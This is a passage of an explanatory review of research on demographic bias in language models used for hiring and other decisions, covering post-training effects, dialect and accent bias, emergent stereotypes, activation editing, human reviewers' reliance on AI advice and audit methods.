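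In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared ten open models before and after post-training. They generated job vacancies and pairs of applicants from data on 76 occupations, changed the name and graduation date of one applicant in each pair, and asked the model which applicant to invite to interview. Each model made 121,600 choices. Most models favoured Black, female and younger applicants. After post-training, the penalty for being older ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points.

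| | Base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in choices explained by fit with the job | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| Variation explained by race, sex and age | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Applicants disfavoured by at least nine of the ten models | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| The same, lowest and highest demographic group | 2.9% to 8.3% | 12.2% to 21.7% |

Post-training made the models better at picking the applicant who suited the job. It also made them agree more, so more applicants lost to their rival in nearly every model. If ten models each chose at random, about 1% of applicants would lose in nine or more. Most of the extra agreement came from judgments of fit, but older applicants were more likely to be disfavoured by nearly every model (20.1%, compared with 14.5% of younger applicants).

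The models were small enough to run on a single processor, and they were given lists of job titles and skills instead of full résumés. An earlier graduation date with the same job history might also make someone look less accomplished for their age, so part of the penalty may not be due to age itself.

Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, found little average discrimination against minority groups. But the same sign of productivity counted for more for candidates in some combinations of groups than in others, a difference that an average can conceal.

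### Why the preferences point different ways

One explanation is that post-training overcorrects. Developers reward answers that avoid old prejudices, and the model learns to favour the groups those prejudices harmed. Wharton's account raises this possibility, and An and colleagues explain the advantage for women in a similar way.

Bone and colleagues' results offer only partial support. On average, post-training moved the models 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points towards Black and female applicants. Nearly all of the shift on race came from Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4, which penalised Black applicants by 7.1 and 6.5 points respectively before post-training and were close to neutral afterwards. The other models barely shifted on race on average, which suggests that most of them already had their preference as base models.

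Age bias changed more consistently, with results for eight of the ten models shifting against older applicants. Granite 4's penalty rose from zero to 10 points. In one family of models whose developer publishes intermediate versions, age bias grew during supervised fine-tuning, the stage that most improved how well the models chose suitable applicants. Developers may have worked hard on race and sex bias but paid less attention to age.

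Findings about bias can also depend on which clue a test uses to signal a person's group, as *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) concludes. A name can suggest social class as well as race, so a model's reaction to it may mix the two. Removing names doesn't remove every clue, since a college or a hobby may also reveal a person's group. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tests 18 models on pairs of résumés without names, in which one version contains such cultural clues and the other is neutral. A fair model should prefer each version equally often.

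Models that look unbiased in simple tests can become biased when the request contains more detail. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their written reasoning did not mention race or sex, so a recruiter who read it would have seen no sign of the bias.

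### Dialects and accents

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can avoid insulting a group by name and still penalise the way its members write. The researchers gave language models the same statements in African American English and standard American English ("I be so happy" versus "I am so happy") without mentioning race, and asked what the writer was like.

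The models linked African American English to adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid", although some described Black people favourably when asked about them explicitly. They also matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, they convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When asked to sentence murderers to life in prison or death, they chose death for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

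Training on human feedback reduced the open prejudice but not the hidden prejudice. That fits how preference training works, since a rater can reject an answer that insults Black people but is unlikely to notice that a model chose "cleaner" for one writer and "professor" for another.

The problem also occurs in German and in recent models. GPT-5 and Llama models rated speakers of German dialects less favourably than speakers of standard German, according to AIhub's *AI language models show bias against regional German dialects* (2025). In the study, by Bui, von der Wense and colleagues, telling the model that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing it text in the dialect. This is the reverse of the American pattern, probably because developers train models to be careful about race but not about regional dialects.

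The procedure an employer chooses may also matter. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) finds stronger dialect bias when a model compares two texts directly.

When a model takes speech as input, the speaker's accent can change its answers even if there are no transcription errors. *VIBE* (2026) measures how much the answers change with accent. In one set of recordings, the average score was 8.25 when speakers asked for advice and 1.97 when the model reviewed job candidates. The set had just 24 speakers, but the models ranked in a similar order on a second set with different accents (a correlation of 0.76), so the differences between models are probably real.

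*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) found mostly small effects in three speech models. LFM2-Audio's answers to speakers with an Eastern European accent scored 0.59 points lower for helpfulness than its answers to speakers with a Southern British accent. For Qwen3-Omni, the largest difference between accents was 0.14 points. The answers were equally respectful in 88% of comparisons, so checking only for respectfulness would not have found the less helpful answers.

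### Stereotypes about groups that don't exist

Cleaning the training text can't remove a prejudice that a model forms while it is working. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested for this kind of prejudice with a hiring game borrowed from psychology. The model advises the mayor of an invented city whose residents come from four villages, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, it sees a vacancy and one applicant from each village, picks one, and learns whether that person succeeded. Each success earns a point. In the main version, every applicant has a 90% chance of success, whatever the job or village.

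If the model picks a Tufa as a lawyer and the hire succeeds, picking another Tufa for the next legal job looks sensible and will probably succeed too. After several rounds, the model has strong evidence that Tufa make good lawyers and none about whether Aima do. This doesn't lose it any points, because an Aima would also have succeeded 90% of the time. Predictive policing has a similar weakness, since officers find crime only where the software sends them.

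Wu and colleagues measured how far people from each village ended up in their own kind of job. Human players scored 0.84 and the most advanced models averaged 1.39, with OpenAI's o3 at 1.83. Newer and larger models did worse, although they do better on standard tests of bias. Those tests consist of isolated questions, so a model can't learn from its own decisions.

Making success rare helped in some cases. If only 10% of hires succeed, the model's first choice usually fails and it tries someone else. GPT-4o then assigned jobs almost at random, which is the fair result here. But when the success rate for each job matched the model's estimates, which ranged from 6% to 87%, its score rose to 0.60 or 0.82, depending on whether it reasoned before answering.

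More information about the applicants also helped, especially if it seemed relevant. In a version about placing refugees in cities, adding age and education lowered the score by 0.70 on average, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. None of these features affected success, so the model was generalising from these features instead.

Asking the models to be fair, or describing the city as one that values diversity, had a limited effect. A bonus worked much better. For each hire, the model earned an extra

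$$\frac{1}{1 + n},$$

where $n$ is the number of people from that village whom it had already hired for that kind of job. After one Tufa lawyer, a second would add half a point and a first Aima lawyer a full point. Nearly all the models then spread jobs more evenly than random choice would have done, though Gemini remained biased. The bonus costs nothing in a game where everyone is equally able. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can reduce the number of successful hires when success rates really differ, for example because of education.

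### Instructions, human checks and internal edits

Post-training has made models much better at passing direct tests of bias. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how readily people link two ideas, to look for bias that direct tests miss. For example, a model might be asked to pair each name in a list with a word about home or a word about work. Eight post-trained models showed stereotypes of race, gender, religion and health across 21 topics.

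In a second test, the models made decisions. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, lists the prompts. In one, the model writes short profiles of two colleagues on the same team and then assigns each colleague a role in a new project. Neither assignment is offensive on its own, and the bias appears only when women repeatedly get the junior role. Bai and colleagues compare two people at a time because psychologists have found that such choices reveal hidden bias better than separate ratings do.

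An instruction not to discriminate is the cheapest correction. Karvonen and Marks report that such instructions, which had eliminated bias in simple tests, failed once the request contained realistic details about the employer. They therefore edited the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading. They first compared activations for texts that differed only in race or sex, to find the direction $u$ in which the two groups differed. In simplified form, the edit to an activation $h$ is

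$$h' = h - \big[(h - m) \cdot u\big]\,u,$$

where $u$ has length 1 and $m$ is the midpoint between the groups' averages. If one group's average is 3 along that direction and the other's is 1, the edit sets everyone to 2 and leaves the rest of the activation alone.

The edit kept the gaps in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1, with little loss of general ability. It worked on realistic requests even though the researchers had found the directions using simple artificial texts. Adversarial debiasing also aims to hide the group, but it requires retraining, while this edit is applied as the model runs. The edit requires access to the model's internals, so an employer could use it on a model with downloadable weights, but only the vendor could use it on a rented model.

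Human review does not reliably correct a model's bias. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose between job applicants of different races, with and without simulated AI recommendations. People showed little bias when choosing without recommendations, but when given biased ones they favoured whichever group the recommendations favoured. When the bias was severe, their decisions were only slightly less biased than the recommendations. Webster cites another experiment in which about 60% of participants failed to spot a biased hiring algorithm even when asked to look for bias.

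### When equal treatment is the wrong answer

A model can learn to ignore differences between groups so thoroughly that it gets facts wrong. For example, men in the United States must register for a possible military draft but women do not have to, so a model that answers as if the rule were the same for both is wrong about the law.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, built a test of 16,000 questions to measure whether language models distinguish between groups when they should. Some questions concern facts, such as who is subject to the military draft. Others require a value judgment, such as whether the same insult does more harm to one group than to another. The researchers tested ten models and found that existing methods of reducing bias could make them worse at drawing these distinctions.

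The factual questions are stronger evidence because anyone can check the answers. The answers marked correct for the other questions depend partly on the politics of whoever wrote the answer key. One of these questions, reproduced in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), is about extra career services to help people become property appraisers, and the possible answers are white Americans, Black Americans or neither. People who oppose race-conscious programmes would consider "neither" the correct answer, not a sign that the model is unaware of group differences.

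Editing a model to ignore a person's sex may be right when it screens engineering applicants but harmful when it answers questions about medicine doses or pregnancy. A developer would need to turn the edit on for some tasks and off for others, and test the model both ways.

### Language models and older methods on the same data

Some developers now take the kind of records that an ordinary classifier would use, write them out as sentences, and give them to a language model. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, compared the two approaches on income, reoffending and credit data, testing eight established corrections on ordinary models and eight on GPT-4o-mini. The language-model corrections either choose which solved examples to put in the request, such as equal numbers from each group, or flip some of the examples' labels.

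The table shows the results for race in the COMPAS data. The gap is the difference between racial groups in the share of people the model correctly predicted would not reoffend.

| | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, uncorrected | 64.6% | 23.6 points |
| Ordinary models, average of eight corrections | 64.0% | 9.5 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, no examples | 64.3% | 77.8 points |
| GPT-4o-mini, average of eight corrections | 59.0% | 49.1 points |

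Without corrections, the language model was as accurate as the ordinary ones, but its gap was more than three times as wide. Across all six tasks, the older methods were significantly fairer in 13 of 18 comparisons and predicted significantly better in 20 of 24. Testing GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Chinese models on the income data did not change the overall result. When given no examples, GPT-5 had a 31.6-point gap between the shares of male and female high earners it identified, compared with 9.6 points for uncorrected ordinary models. All four models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

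Earlier studies had reported better results for language models, partly because they used test sets with equal numbers of each group and outcome. Li and colleagues found that the gap in selection rates more than doubled when they used the data's natural proportions instead. A balanced test set gives every group the same base rate, which removes one source of the gap. The small number of high-earning women in the income data may also contribute to the gap. A random sample of 512 people contains only about 20 of them, against 128 in a balanced sample, and chance alone can produce a large gap in a group that small.

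Training a language model on all the records instead of 16 examples improved it considerably, but it was not significantly fairer than the older methods in any comparison and predicted better in only 37.5% of them. A lender whose data already fit in a table has little reason to switch to a language model from the older methods, which are cheaper and easier to check.

### Neutral because it cannot judge

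A hiring system satisfies demographic parity if it gives every applicant the same score or chooses by lottery. Webster tested whether some chatbots look fair because they score applicants uniformly or at random. The audit, run in 2025, gave the free versions of eight services three fictitious résumés, for jobs in finance, human resources and fraud prevention. Each résumé appeared under 18 names and without a name.

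Grok 3 looked almost perfectly neutral. Adding a name that suggested any of six combinations of race and sex did not change its average score for the finance or human resources résumé. Webster then scored all three résumés, without names, for the human resources job.

| Résumé | ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human resources manager | 83 | 92 |
| Call-centre team manager | 61 | 92 |
| Senior finance manager | 24 | 89 |

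Grok did respond to some of the content, but it rewarded financial terms even where they made no sense. It gave a restaurant worker's résumé 15 out of 100 for a finance director's job. The score rose to 92 after Webster added irrelevant uses of these terms, such as a mention of overhearing a conversation about working capital. GPT-4o gave both versions low scores and described the second as satire.

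A competent model can still be unfair. The added terms did not mislead Gemini 2.5 Flash either, yet it scored the underqualified fraud-prevention candidate 8 to 24 points lower when the résumé had a name than when it had none. This happened for all six groups, so a test that compared only one group's names with another's would have understated how much names affected the scores.

Webster recommends that employers test competence and bias together by including applicants who are clearly unsuited to the job. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, automate this test in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. Language models write résumés for suitable and unsuitable candidates, then add one clue at a time about the candidate's sex, age, place of residence, language or disability. Including unsuitable candidates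 lets the audit detect clues that wrongly help a candidate as well as clues that wrongly hurt one.

In a demonstration with 100 candidates and five jobs, no clue shifted scores or shortlists beyond the permitted limits. Some results were borderline on measures of how far candidates moved in the ranking and how well the ranking put suitable people first. One of these came from the neutral résumés, which contained no clue, so an auditor who had skipped that comparison could have mistaken poor ranking for bias.
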